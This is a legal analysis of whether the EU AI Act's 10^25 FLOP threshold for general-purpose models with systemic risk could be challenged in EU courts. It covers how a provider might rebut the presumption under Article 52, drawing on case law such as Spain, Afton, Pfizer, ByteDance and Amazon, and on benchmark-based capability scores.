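*Spain* shows what it takes to defeat a law. The Council had reformed its subsidies for cotton in 2004, so that farmers received 65% of the old aid whatever they grew and 35% only if they grew cotton. The stated aim was to keep cotton profitable enough for farmers not to abandon it. The Commission had calculated the annual margin per hectare in Spain as follows:

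€750 (sale of cotton) + €1,039 (cotton aid) − €1,045 (costs) = €744

The margin for cotton was between those for durum wheat (€334) and maize (€914), so cotton seemed safe. But the Commission had left out fixed labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families. Spain put the full costs at €1,861.81, which would turn the margin into a loss of about €73.

The Court of Justice held that labour costs were plainly relevant, however hard the data were to collect. It did not decide whose figures were right. The institutions had also failed to examine how the reform would affect the local plants that process raw cotton, although farmers could not grow cotton economically without those plants. The court annulled the scheme because the Council had not shown that it had considered all the relevant factors.

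The victory was partly procedural. To avoid confusion, the court kept the annulled rules in effect until the Council replaced them. The new regulation came in 2008 and, according to Parltrack, was based on an impact assessment and a consultation.

A provider that wants to rely on *Spain* must name a fact as obviously relevant as labour costs are to the profitability of farming. Algorithmic progress is a poor candidate, because Recital 111 mentions it as a reason to adjust the threshold. The cost of compliance is a better one. The legislature has broad discretion, but it must still consider whether its aims justify serious economic harm to the affected companies. No public document appears to estimate what Article 55 would cost a provider.

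The provider's best ground for a challenge is the relationship between compute and danger. Under recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and of systemic risk. If the Parliament and the Council could produce no evidence from 2023 or 2024 on how well compute predicts risk, the provider could argue that they had ignored the question they considered decisive. The two institutions would probably cite the research on scaling, the developers' own tests and the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. That evidence would be limited, but so was the evidence the court accepted in *Afton*.

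The two cases differ in what the institutions claimed to know. The cotton aid was meant to secure a particular economic result, and the calculation behind it was incomplete. The fuel limits were a cautious response to an admitted gap in knowledge. The compute threshold looks more like the fuel limits, so *Spain* is hard to apply unless the files show that lawmakers relied on a specific calculation that was wrong.

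#### The missing impact assessment

In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17), the Czech government argued that lawmakers had tightened the rules on firearms without enough information. The Commission had promised in a 2016 agreement with the Parliament and the Council to carry out impact assessments, but prepared none for this law. EU Law Analysis (2020) explains that the Commission did not have time for a careful one.

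The Court of Justice dismissed the action in December 2019. It held that lawmakers should normally have an impact assessment if a law is likely to have significant effects. However, the lack of one does not breach the principle of proportionality if a particular situation requires lawmakers to do without it and they have enough other information to judge whether the measure is proportionate.

In the firearms case, the Commission had two evaluations of the existing rules and nine studies on subjects such as reactivated weapons and the guns used in mass shootings. It had also consulted national authorities, manufacturers, dealers, collectors and researchers, and the Parliament had held a public hearing.

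Defenders of the AI Act could point out that the amendment that was not assessed was made during negotiations. Under the 2016 agreement, the Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". The omission is therefore easier to excuse here than in the firearms case, where the Commission had drafted the contested rules.

The provider would focus on the two conditions. The year between the launch of ChatGPT and the deal was long enough for a short study, and the court might doubt that the matter was as urgent as the threat of terrorism. More importantly, nothing known about the AI Act's legislative file compares with the nine studies. The lack of an impact assessment would not by itself invalidate the threshold, but it leaves the Commission without the document that would most easily prove what lawmakers considered.

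### The 45-million-user threshold

In 2025 the General Court twice upheld a numerical threshold for systemic risk. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, and Amazon had each contested their designation as "very large online platforms" under the Digital Services Act. Zalando lost in September (T-348/23) and Amazon lost in November (T-367/23).

#### Systemic risk

Amazon argued that its shop could not create systemic risk because online marketplaces do not form an interdependent system. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, the court rejected this argument and held that risks are systemic when they threaten society at large and could reach a substantial share of people in the EU. They need not spread from one company to another, as in a banking crisis.

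The AI Act defines systemic risk differently, but the court's reasoning helps the Commission answer critics who say that AI models pose no "systemic" risk in the financial sense. The court also considered it enough that marketplaces *could* pose systemic risks. Amazon's policies against illegal content did not exclude it from the class.

#### Freedom to conduct a business and proportionality

The court accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, because they can be costly, affect its organisation and require complex technical solutions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the court found the interference justified by the aim of preventing those risks. Amazon's right-to-property claim also failed, because the duties were mainly administrative and did not deprive Amazon of its platform.

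Amazon's most relevant argument was that the Commission should have to examine each platform's qualities instead of counting users. King and Van Standen (2025), in *Amazon v Commission*, report that the Commission produced evidence that it had considered such criteria and rejected them because they would create legal uncertainty and make the process longer and more expensive. The court agreed that such criteria would not achieve the law's aims with less burden. It had already dismissed a similar suggestion in *Zalando*.

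The Commission can defend the compute presumption on the same grounds. Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, whereas a full evaluation of each model would take months. The AI Act is also more flexible than the DSA, since a provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

#### Equal treatment

The principle of equal treatment forbids the legislature from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective reason. Amazon objected that smaller marketplaces were exempt from the duties even though dangerous products were more common on them. The court answered that Amazon had not substantiated this and that, in any case, a large platform exposes more people to a dangerous product. It found the distinction neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate.

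This reasoning is harder to apply to AI. The number of users directly measures how many people a harmful product or post can reach, which is one part of the risk. Forty-five million is also a tenth of the EU's population, which connects the figure to risk to society as a whole. Training compute measures an input to a model's development and relates to public risk only through the two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to harm.

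An AI provider would also have better evidence than Amazon did. It could cite published test scores showing that some models below 10^25 FLOP outperform older ones above it. This would suggest that models on either side of the threshold are comparable, or even that the threshold catches the less capable models and misses the more capable ones. The Commission would reply that the threshold only creates an initial presumption, and that the Act has means to remove models wrongly caught and add models wrongly missed. This reply will be more convincing if the Commission can show that it has used those means.

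*GC* (Pingen, 2025) reports that in *Zalando* the court accepted that more than 83 million people were exposed to the platform, and rejected arguments based on legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. Zalando was therefore far above the user threshold, whether or not that threshold was lawful. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be a more sympathetic applicant than one whose model used fifty times the threshold, although the legal test is the same.

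#### The appeals

Neither judgment is final. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice (C-724/25 P), and so has Amazon, as Tar (2026) reported in February in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission won the Amazon case but has also appealed (C-47/26 P). It argues that the General Court should not have let Amazon use a plea of illegality against certain provisions of the DSA, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Court of Justice agrees, an AI provider may find it harder to challenge the threshold by citing the burden of Article 55. As of early December 2026, the Court appears not to have published a judgment in any of these appeals.

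### The *Pfizer* questions applied to Article 51(2)

Neither the Amazon nor the Zalando case turned on the precautionary principle. If a court did apply it to the compute threshold, the two sides could answer the *Pfizer* questions like this:

| Question | The provider's case | The Commission's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did lawmakers consider how likely and how serious the harm was? | They listed possible harms but did not estimate how likely they were | The harms include mass casualties, so even a small probability justifies duties that leave the model on sale |
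| Did scientific data support each link by mid-2024? | Scaling research predicted a model's errors, not its dangers | Scaling research supported the first link, and developers' tests supported the second |
| Did independent experts assess the risk? | No expert body assessed the threshold | Published research can take the place of an official opinion, as in *Alpharma* and *Afton* |
| Did lawmakers weigh costs and milder measures? | No public document estimates the costs, and the US had chosen reporting duties alone | The rule covered a handful of well-funded companies and allowed them to rebut the presumption |
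| Did they provide for review? | The Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold | The Commission can change it by delegated act at any time |

The most serious gap is the lack of an expert assessment. In *Pfizer*, an official committee had analysed most of the steps by which harm could occur, and the Council disagreed with it about what to do. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable committee whether a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is dangerous. The strict language in *Pfizer*, under which a measure adopted without adequate scientific information is arbitrary, would help the provider's challenge.

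But a court reviewing the AI Act would probably follow *Afton* rather than *Pfizer*, because *Afton* came from the Court of Justice and concerned legislation, while *Pfizer* came from the lower court and concerned a ban that the Council adopted under an existing directive. Scattered public studies were enough in *Afton*, so the judges would look for reputable sources that describe a plausible route from advanced models to severe harm. Such sources existed before June 2024.

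The provider could challenge the choice of duties more strongly, because EU law requires lawmakers to choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. Lawmakers could have used compute to trigger only notification and testing, and reserved mitigation and security duties for models that performed badly in the tests. Heim and Koessler recommended something close to this, and the American order showed that reporting duties could be imposed on their own.

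However, the milder measure must achieve the aim equally well. In the firearms case, the court dismissed the alternatives proposed by the Czech Republic partly because the studies recommended them as additions to the new restrictions, not as substitutes. The Commission would argue that a model can be stolen or misused while its provider is still testing it, so the provider must secure it before the results are known. A court applying the "manifestly inappropriate" test would probably accept this argument.

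### Whether later science can make the threshold unlawful

Most of the evidence against the 10^25 threshold dates from 2025 and 2026, so the provider needs a way to use it. The first obstacle is *Agrarproduktion Staebelow GmbH v Landrat des Landkreises Bad Doberan* (2006), in which the Court of Justice repeated that the validity of an EU law cannot depend on a retrospective assessment of how well it worked.

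The case arose in January 2002, when a cow from a German farm tested positive for BSE ("mad cow disease"). EU law required the authorities to slaughter the animals born or reared with it, and the farm lost 52 cattle. The farm argued that this was disproportionate, citing later statistics from tests on German cattle.

Two passages in the judgment could help an AI provider. In the first, the court said that when new information changes the perception of a risk, or shows that milder measures can contain it, the institutions must bring about an amendment to the legislation (paragraph 40). It placed this duty particularly on the Commission, which can propose legislation. The case law therefore imposes this duty even where a statute does not mention it, and Article 51(3) of the AI Act states it explicitly for the threshold.

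In the second passage, the judges examined whether the slaughter rule was still proportionate when the authorities applied it in 2002 (paragraphs 46 to 48). They observed that the regulation allowed the rule to be adapted. They then considered a scientific committee's opinion, issued after the regulation was adopted, which confirmed that slaughtering the animals reduced the risk further than testing and removing dangerous tissue. The farm's own statistics also weakened its case, because they showed that the infection rate among the culled animals in 2001 was about 32 times that among healthy slaughtered cattle.

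The court did not say what it would have done if the new opinion had been unfavourable to the rule. But it would have had no reason to examine the opinion if later science could never matter. *Schrems* (2015), a case on data transfers to the United States, supports this reading. The Court of Justice held that judges reviewing a Commission decision from 2000 must consider circumstances that arose after its adoption. The Commission had a duty to check periodically whether that decision was still justified. The precedent is imperfect because it concerned a Commission decision, not legislation.

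The provider could combine these cases to argue that when the Commission applies the presumption to a model in, say, 2027, the court should ask whether 10^25 was still defensible at that time. Article 51(3) supports this argument because it requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. In *Staebelow* the later opinion supported the existing rule, whereas the Joint Research Centre's October 2025 study recommends raising the threshold tenfold and says that older models above it probably pose no systemic risk.

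The Commission has good replies. The study based the increase partly on a regulator's limited capacity. The evidence on algorithmic progress and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models also count against raising the threshold. If a court admitted later science, it would have to admit all of it, including the evidence on hacking, which makes the inference from capability to harm better supported than it was in 2024.

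Experts disagree about whether the threshold should be raised or lowered, which also protects the Commission. If there is evidence for both, leaving the threshold in place for a time is hard to call a manifest error. But the Commission cannot use this defence indefinitely. The BSE rules show that authorities can respond quickly. The EU narrowed the slaughter requirement from the whole herd to the animals most at risk before the regulation applied, and amended the relevant annex again in 2002, 2003 and 2004. The compute threshold has not changed since 2024. The Commission might present the legislature's 2026 amendments to other parts of the AI Act as tacit approval of the threshold, but there is no sign that anyone re-examined the figure.

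The provider must also show that the outdated threshold harms it. A developer with one of the most capable models of 2027 would gain nothing from proving that 10^25 is too low to identify the leading models, because its own model would still belong in the class. The argument would help a provider whose model barely exceeds the threshold and is clearly weaker than competing models that are not classified. But that provider can usually request an exemption instead, and the court may consider this the proper remedy for a rule that fits most cases but not all.

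### The likely outcome

A challenge to the threshold as lawmakers adopted it would probably fail, with an estimated chance of success of about one in ten. Nearly all of that chance depends on the unpublished files. If they showed that the negotiators chose 10^25 purely as a bargain between governments, and that nobody had considered evidence on risk, *Spain* would become a serious threat to the threshold. That result is unlikely because, under *Afton*, the institutions can rely on any reputable research that was public at the time.

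The argument based on later science is somewhat more promising, with perhaps a one in six chance of success for a weak model just above the threshold. That chance will grow each year that the Commission neither adjusts the threshold nor explains why it has kept it. A reasoned review would remove much of the risk of a successful challenge, even if it left the number unchanged.

EU courts prefer to interpret a law so that it complies with general principles, if its wording allows. Judges who had doubts about the 10^25 threshold could therefore uphold it on the ground that it is only a presumption, and insist that the Commission give providers a genuine opportunity to rebut it.

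## Rebutting the presumption for a model above the threshold

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has one formal opportunity to show that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure but leaves unclear how much the provider must prove. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply many of the missing details. The Commission approved them in draft on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025). The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but it has said it will base its enforcement on them (paragraph 9 of the July text).

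### From notification to decision

In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before training begins and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold (paragraph 31). The two-week notification period can therefore begin before training does. A provider with a lower estimate must keep counting compute throughout the model's life. The notification gives the total to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider calculated it (paragraph 32). Providers file it through a secure platform called EU SEND.

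Under Article 52(2), a provider submits any arguments against classification with its notification. If the Commission intends to reject them, it sends the provider a draft decision, hears its comments and gives it access to the file, except for other companies' business secrets (paragraph 36). These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the Commission could not remove them by rewriting its guidelines. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

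Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties (paragraph 41). If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider (paragraph 42). A provider whose model never had high-impact capabilities could dispute this second point by arguing that Article 51 never covered the model and that the Commission cannot fine the provider for the months before the decision. The Commission would answer that the presumption applies until the provider rebuts it.

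The Commission can also reverse an acceptance if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much stronger, or if the provider's information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. When the facts change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

### A test borrowed from the Digital Markets Act

When a provider disputes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission asks whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption (paragraph 37). Those words come from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on companies that contest their gatekeeper status, and do not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. The Commission's sentence on the burden of proof (paragraph 34) also repeats a recital of the DMA almost word for word.

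| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must submit | Sufficiently substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, it does not meet the conditions for gatekeepers | Sufficiently substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks |
| When the Commission can reject them at once | They do not manifestly call the presumptions into question | They are not sufficiently substantiated, and the provider has not demonstrated that the model presents no systemic risks |
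| What follows if they are strong enough | A market investigation | Acceptance, with no stage in between |
| Time limit for the first decision | 45 working days | None |

The DMA dates from 2022, so the drafters of Article 52 had its text available. They used the opening of its Article 3(5) but left out "manifestly". A provider would say the omission was deliberate. The Commission would reply that Article 52 still contains "exceptionally" and "demonstrate", and that demonstrating a fact is harder than calling its opposite into question. On that view, the guidelines are more generous than the Act.

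The provider's better argument is that the two procedures have different purposes. In the DMA the phrase works as a filter, and a company that gets through it receives a full investigation, as Microsoft did for its Edge browser. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* recounts that Microsoft filed its arguments with its notification in July 2023. The Commission then investigated and closed the case in Microsoft's favour in February 2024. The AI Act has no second stage, so if the Commission applies the filter to AI models, a provider with serious but not overwhelming evidence will lose before anyone has examined the model closely.

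### How ByteDance's rebuttal failed

The leading judgment on the phrase concerns TikTok. ByteDance accepted in court that it met the DMA's thresholds, since TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022 and ByteDance's worldwide market value exceeded €75 billion. But it argued that its EU turnover was low and that its value came mainly from China. It also argued that it had no "ecosystem" of connected services, that its users also used rival platforms, and that it was smaller than other social networks, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024).

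The Commission rejected these arguments without an investigation. ByteDance sued (T-1077/23), arguing that the Commission had demanded "convincing" evidence when doubts should have been enough to require a closer look.

The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) went against ByteDance. The court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company has to undermine the presumptions with "a high degree of plausibility", and merely raising doubts is not enough (paragraph 71). ByteDance's low EU turnover did not help it, because the law treats turnover and market value as alternatives and ByteDance met the second (paragraph 85). The court also found that TikTok was no longer a challenger, since within a few years it had reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, even though Meta and YouTube had both launched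 competing short-video services.

Some passages of the judgment favour companies. The Commission cannot demand evidence that conclusively disproves the presumption (paragraph 66). It cannot dismiss an argument merely because the company has not quantified it, provided that the argument relates directly to what the law presumes (paragraph 51). The court also rejected a narrow reading of which evidence is admissible, because it would have made one of the presumptions impossible to rebut in practice (paragraph 50).

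ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P), and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026 in its Grand Chamber of 15 judges, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket Everyone Looks Small* reports that ByteDance's main argument at the hearing was that the General Court had merged two tests. ByteDance said a company needs arguments backed by evidence to get an investigation, not conclusive proof that it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission answered that TikTok's explosive growth was exactly what the law was meant to address, Courthouse News reported.

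On 15 October Advocate General Andrea Biondi, whose advice does not bind the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and restated it as arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi added that the Commission *must* open an investigation once a company meets that standard, although the DMA says that it "may". He also considered that the company has to submit all its evidence with the notification. The court had asked him to address only part of the appeal, and it does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

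Even if ByteDance loses, the judgment will not settle the standard for AI models. The General Court relied on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 contains only the first. Biondi called it "unfortunate" that the General Court used "exceptionally". If the Court of Justice agrees with him, the high standard would depend on "manifestly", which the AI Act lacks. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling, so the Commission could not easily present that standard as a general principle of EU law.

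A court would probably still require solid evidence from an AI provider, because "demonstrate" implies a high standard. The wording will matter most in close cases, where the provider has shown that its model is probably outside the leading group but some test results suggest otherwise.

### Whether weak capabilities are enough

Article 52(2) refers to a model that does not present "systemic risks", while the compute presumption concerns high-impact capabilities. The Commission connects the two through the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has therefore shown that the model presents no systemic risk in the legal sense (paragraph 34), and does not also have to prove that the model is harmless.

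Oddly, under this reading an older or weaker model can do great damage and still fall outside the definition. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises the Act on that ground, citing ordinary image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. But the Commission's reading helps the provider of a model that lags behind the leading ones, and the Commission would find it hard to abandon that reading in court.

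The reverse case is more difficult. Suppose a model is among the most capable, but its provider believes that it poses no systemic risk. On the reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, high capability is not enough without a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Much then depends on the requirement that the risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which could mean several things:

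- that the *type* of risk exists only in the most advanced models, which would exclude most of the familiar dangers, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation
- that the *level* of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models
- that the risk comes from abilities the advanced models have, even if many other models share them.

The paper concludes that the second meaning fits the Act best, partly because Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. A provider could use this meaning in its argument by testing how much more its model helps people with a dangerous task than older models that anyone can obtain do. If the difference were negligible for each of the main dangers, the model would add little risk despite its high general scores.

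The Commission accepts in principle that a model with high-impact capabilities may present no systemic risks (paragraph 33). But it refuses to count the provider's existing or planned mitigations (paragraph 40). In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and controlling. This conflicts with the paper's example, in which a model with near-perfect safeguards would fall outside the class.

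The Commission's argument is stronger where the safeguard is separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If the filter took the model out of the class, Article 55 would no longer oblige the provider to maintain the filter. The position is less clear for choices made during training. A developer that removes papers on dangerous viruses from the training data reduces the risk, but also makes the model less capable in virology. The Commission lists "data curation" among the information relevant to capabilities (paragraph 35), so the provider should present the omission as evidence about capabilities. It could add that Article 52(2) refers to the model's "specific characteristics", and that these include gaps in what the model has learned.

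### Measuring capability with benchmarks

To show that a model is not among the most advanced, the provider needs a way to compare it with other models. The Commission will accept actual benchmark results or forecasts, but has not prescribed particular tests or a pass mark. The most detailed proposal, from another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, is to combine several test results into one score (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*).

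They ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge and reasoning; GPQA-diamond, whose science questions can take an expert more than half an hour; the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH; and HumanEval, a programming test. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

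score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

This one score accounts for 69% of the variation in the results. Dropping any one of the tests hardly changes the ranking. The four tests carry almost equal weight after adjusting for how widely results vary on each, so a simple average would work nearly as well.

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model chosen by the regulator. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example of a reference model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the compute threshold, scored only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, scored 1.83. By these scores, only DeepSeek-V3 of the two has high-impact capabilities, but the presumption would have covered only Llama 3.1 405B.

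To save money, they suggest testing in stages, with illustrative cutoffs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH, and a model that scores below 40% on the first and 45% on the second would also stop there. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

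Hobbhahn and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, and one result shows how easily such a test can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, close to the bottom of the list, because it kept running out of space before giving an answer, although elsewhere it had matched some of the world's best models at mathematics. A provider that wants to avoid classification would benefit from such a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend exact instructions for each test, and say that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the same method. They add that a low score would also put off the provider's customers.

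The choice of reference model matters more than the formula. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic reference than GPT-4o, and they advised updating the tests and the cut-off every six months. They left the choice of reference model to the regulator because it depends on law and policy as well as science. They did not claim that their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the method, so a provider can use it as evidence but not as a safe harbour.

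### A model just over the line

Consider a developer that plans a language model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

The main training run alone exceeds the threshold by 8%, and any later training will add to the total. The developer could stay below the threshold by training on 13.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and leave a little room for post-training. If it keeps all its data, it has to notify, and would report about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP plus any post-training.

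Suppose the developer forecasts the results in the first column below. The other two columns come from the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, in which o3-mini scored highest.

| Test | The new model (assumed) | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80% | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| GPQA-diamond | 65% | 43.9% | 66.2% |
| MATH, hardest level | 85% | 47.6% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 92% | 90.2% | 97.0% |
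| Combined score | 2.73 | 0.99 | 3.11 |

The new model has high-impact capabilities by a wide margin if the reference is GPT-4o, but not if it is o3-mini. Both reference models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the provider should insist on a comparison with the most advanced models at the time of notification. The guidelines support this comparison, since the Commission writes that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability (paragraph 38).

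The provider should not rely on these four tests alone. The highest possible score is 4.90, and models that get nearly everything right cluster just below it. A model far behind the leaders in practice can score close to them on an easy test, as the HumanEval results suggest. Harder tests, especially of long tasks that a model must complete on its own, would show the gap more clearly.

#### What to file

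A convincing submission would contain:

- the compute figure, the method behind it and the small margin above the threshold, because the Commission takes the size of the excess into account (paragraph 39)
- results or forecasts on a broad set of tests, next to those of named leading models under the same conditions, with the range of error
- the model's design, data, training methods, expected tools and context length (the amount of text it can handle at once), all of which the Commission strongly advises providers to include
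- tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, in case the model is unusually strong in one of them
- any plans for further training, and an undertaking to notify the Commission again if the results exceed the forecast.

The provider should also explain where the leading group ends. The definition refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, so trailing the best one is little evidence against designation. Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the cut-off between the weakest model in the leading group and the strongest one outside it, but do not say how large the group is. The provider could rank its model against all recent ones and estimate how many months it trails the leaders. If twenty or more models from several companies are clearly better, the Commission would struggle to call the provider's model one of the most advanced.

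Timing is the main practical difficulty. Once a provider settles its training plan, it knows that the model will cross the threshold and has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must include any arguments for rebutting the presumption, even though the model does not exist yet. The provider should therefore make its forecasts from smaller training runs before it commits to the plan.

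The finished model may then turn out weaker than forecast. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi and applies his view to the AI Act, the Commission could ignore the new results. The provider would have good reasons to object. The DMA requires the Commission to decide within 45 working days, which helps to justify a strict cut-off for evidence, but Article 52 of the AI Act sets no time limit. The provider also cannot submit test results before the model exists. If the Commission refused to consider them later, providers who notified on time would find the presumption very hard to rebut. The natural time to submit the results is with the provider's comments on the draft decision.

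### Mistakes that would undo a refusal

Two judgments from 2026 indicate how the General Court would review a refusal. In *Meta v Commission* (T-1078/23), Meta challenged its designation as a gatekeeper for Messenger and for Marketplace, where Facebook's users buy and sell goods. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (3 June 2026), the General Court struck down the designation for Marketplace but upheld the one for Messenger because Meta's arguments did not manifestly call the presumptions into question.

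Five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta had limited how many items each user could list on Marketplace. This removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and did not analyse the change. The court held that the legality of a decision depends on the facts at the time it is adopted, and it found the Commission's reasons partly "hypothetical and incomplete". An AI provider could cite the judgment if the Commission compared its model with leading models that newer ones had already overtaken, or if it ignored final test results that had replaced a forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission's mistake concerned what kind of service Marketplace was, a question that comes before rebuttal.

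The judgment on Microsoft's Edge browser shows what a successful rebuttal looks like. Edge met the threshold for user numbers, but the Commission decided in Microsoft's favour. Opera, a rival browser company, asked the court to overturn that decision (T-357/24). Opera saw Edge as the gate through which Windows users must pass to download another browser, according to Stanciuc's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026). The court dismissed the action on 2 September 2026. It held that the Commission could rely on Edge's low usage and compare Edge with other browsers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Digital Markets Act* (2026). It also allowed the Commission to consider that Edge runs on the Blink engine, which reduces Microsoft's control over the product.

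Comparison with rivals should carry even more weight under the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. In the Edge case, the court also accepted that Opera was directly and individually concerned by a decision addressed to Microsoft. A competing developer might therefore try to challenge the Commission's acceptance of a provider's rebuttal, although it would have to show that the decision affected it in a similar way.

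For the model in the example, a court would probably annul a refusal if the Commission:

- treated the compute figure as conclusive and did not engage with the test results, which would make the presumption irrebuttable
- demanded final proof that the model could never pose a systemic risk
- measured the model against a fixed or outdated level of capability, contrary to its own guidelines
- relied on its own tests of the model without giving the provider a chance to comment on them.

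The last of these could be a problem for the method of Hobbhahn and colleagues, who suggest that the regulator keep some test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The Commission could protect the questions and still disclose the scores, the testing conditions and enough examples for the provider to spot a mistake like the one with R1. If it withheld those too, the provider could hardly defend itself. Courts normally annul a decision for breach of the right to be heard only if the provider might have achieved a different result without the breach, but an undisclosed testing error would meet that condition.

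The provider is much less likely to win if it challenges the Commission's judgment. The Commission may reasonably prefer one set of tests to another, give more weight to programming than to general knowledge, or define the leading group broadly, as long as it explains why. Judges would intervene only for a manifest error. The chance that a court would annul a refusal in this example is perhaps one in three, mostly because the Commission might give poor reasons the first time it applies the procedure.

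### The burden of proof and precaution

In *Pfizer*, the institutions had to show that the antibiotic posed a risk, and the company did not have to prove it was safe. Article 52(2) seems to reverse this burden. The *ByteDance* judgment does not resolve the conflict, because the DMA concerns market power rather than uncertain dangers. A company can count its users and calculate its turnover, but no developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a large-scale harm.

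Whether the burden of proof is fair therefore depends largely on what the provider has to prove. It is fair if the provider only has to show that its model is less capable than the leading models, because the provider holds most of the evidence, the comparison is possible, and the model stays on sale while the Commission considers the file. The Commission's communication on precaution also allows such a burden in particular cases.

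A court could take the Commission's phrase "burden of adducing evidence" literally. The provider would then have to produce credible evidence that its model is outside the leading group. Once it had done so, the Commission could not rely on the presumption alone and would have to respond with evidence about the model. This approach would satisfy the duty of careful examination and make the threshold easier to defend.

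The fit with the precaution cases is much worse when the provider of a highly capable model disputes only the risk. The provider must prove the absence of risk without counting its safeguards, even though the scientific questions are unsettled. In the triclosan case, the chemicals agency had to point to evidence that the substance might be harmful before it could make the company investigate. By analogy, the Commission should have to identify a plausible danger from models of this kind before it rejects the provider's arguments. It can now do so for hacking and biological weapons, at least for the leading general-purpose models. This would be harder for a model with an unusual design or a narrow range of strengths, such as one that excels at mathematics but knows little biology and cannot operate other software.

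## Designating a model on the Annex XIII criteria

A designation under Article 52(4) of the AI Act is more open to a challenge based on *Pfizer* than any other act a provider can contest. The Commission cannot rely on the compute presumption or on the discretion that courts allow the legislature. It must fully justify designating the particular model, and the provider has nothing to prove at the outset.

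Designation on the Annex XIII criteria exists for models that the threshold does not cover. Under its guidelines, the European Commission can also designate a model on these criteria after accepting the provider's rebuttal of its systemic-risk classification (paragraph 42).

The guidelines treat designation under Article 52(1) separately, confining it to providers that should have notified the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities but did not (paragraph 45). Such a provider has had the Article 55 duties since its model first had those capabilities, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify. A provider designated on the Annex XIII criteria has the duties only from the day the Commission informs it of the designation (paragraph 46).

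### What the criteria measure

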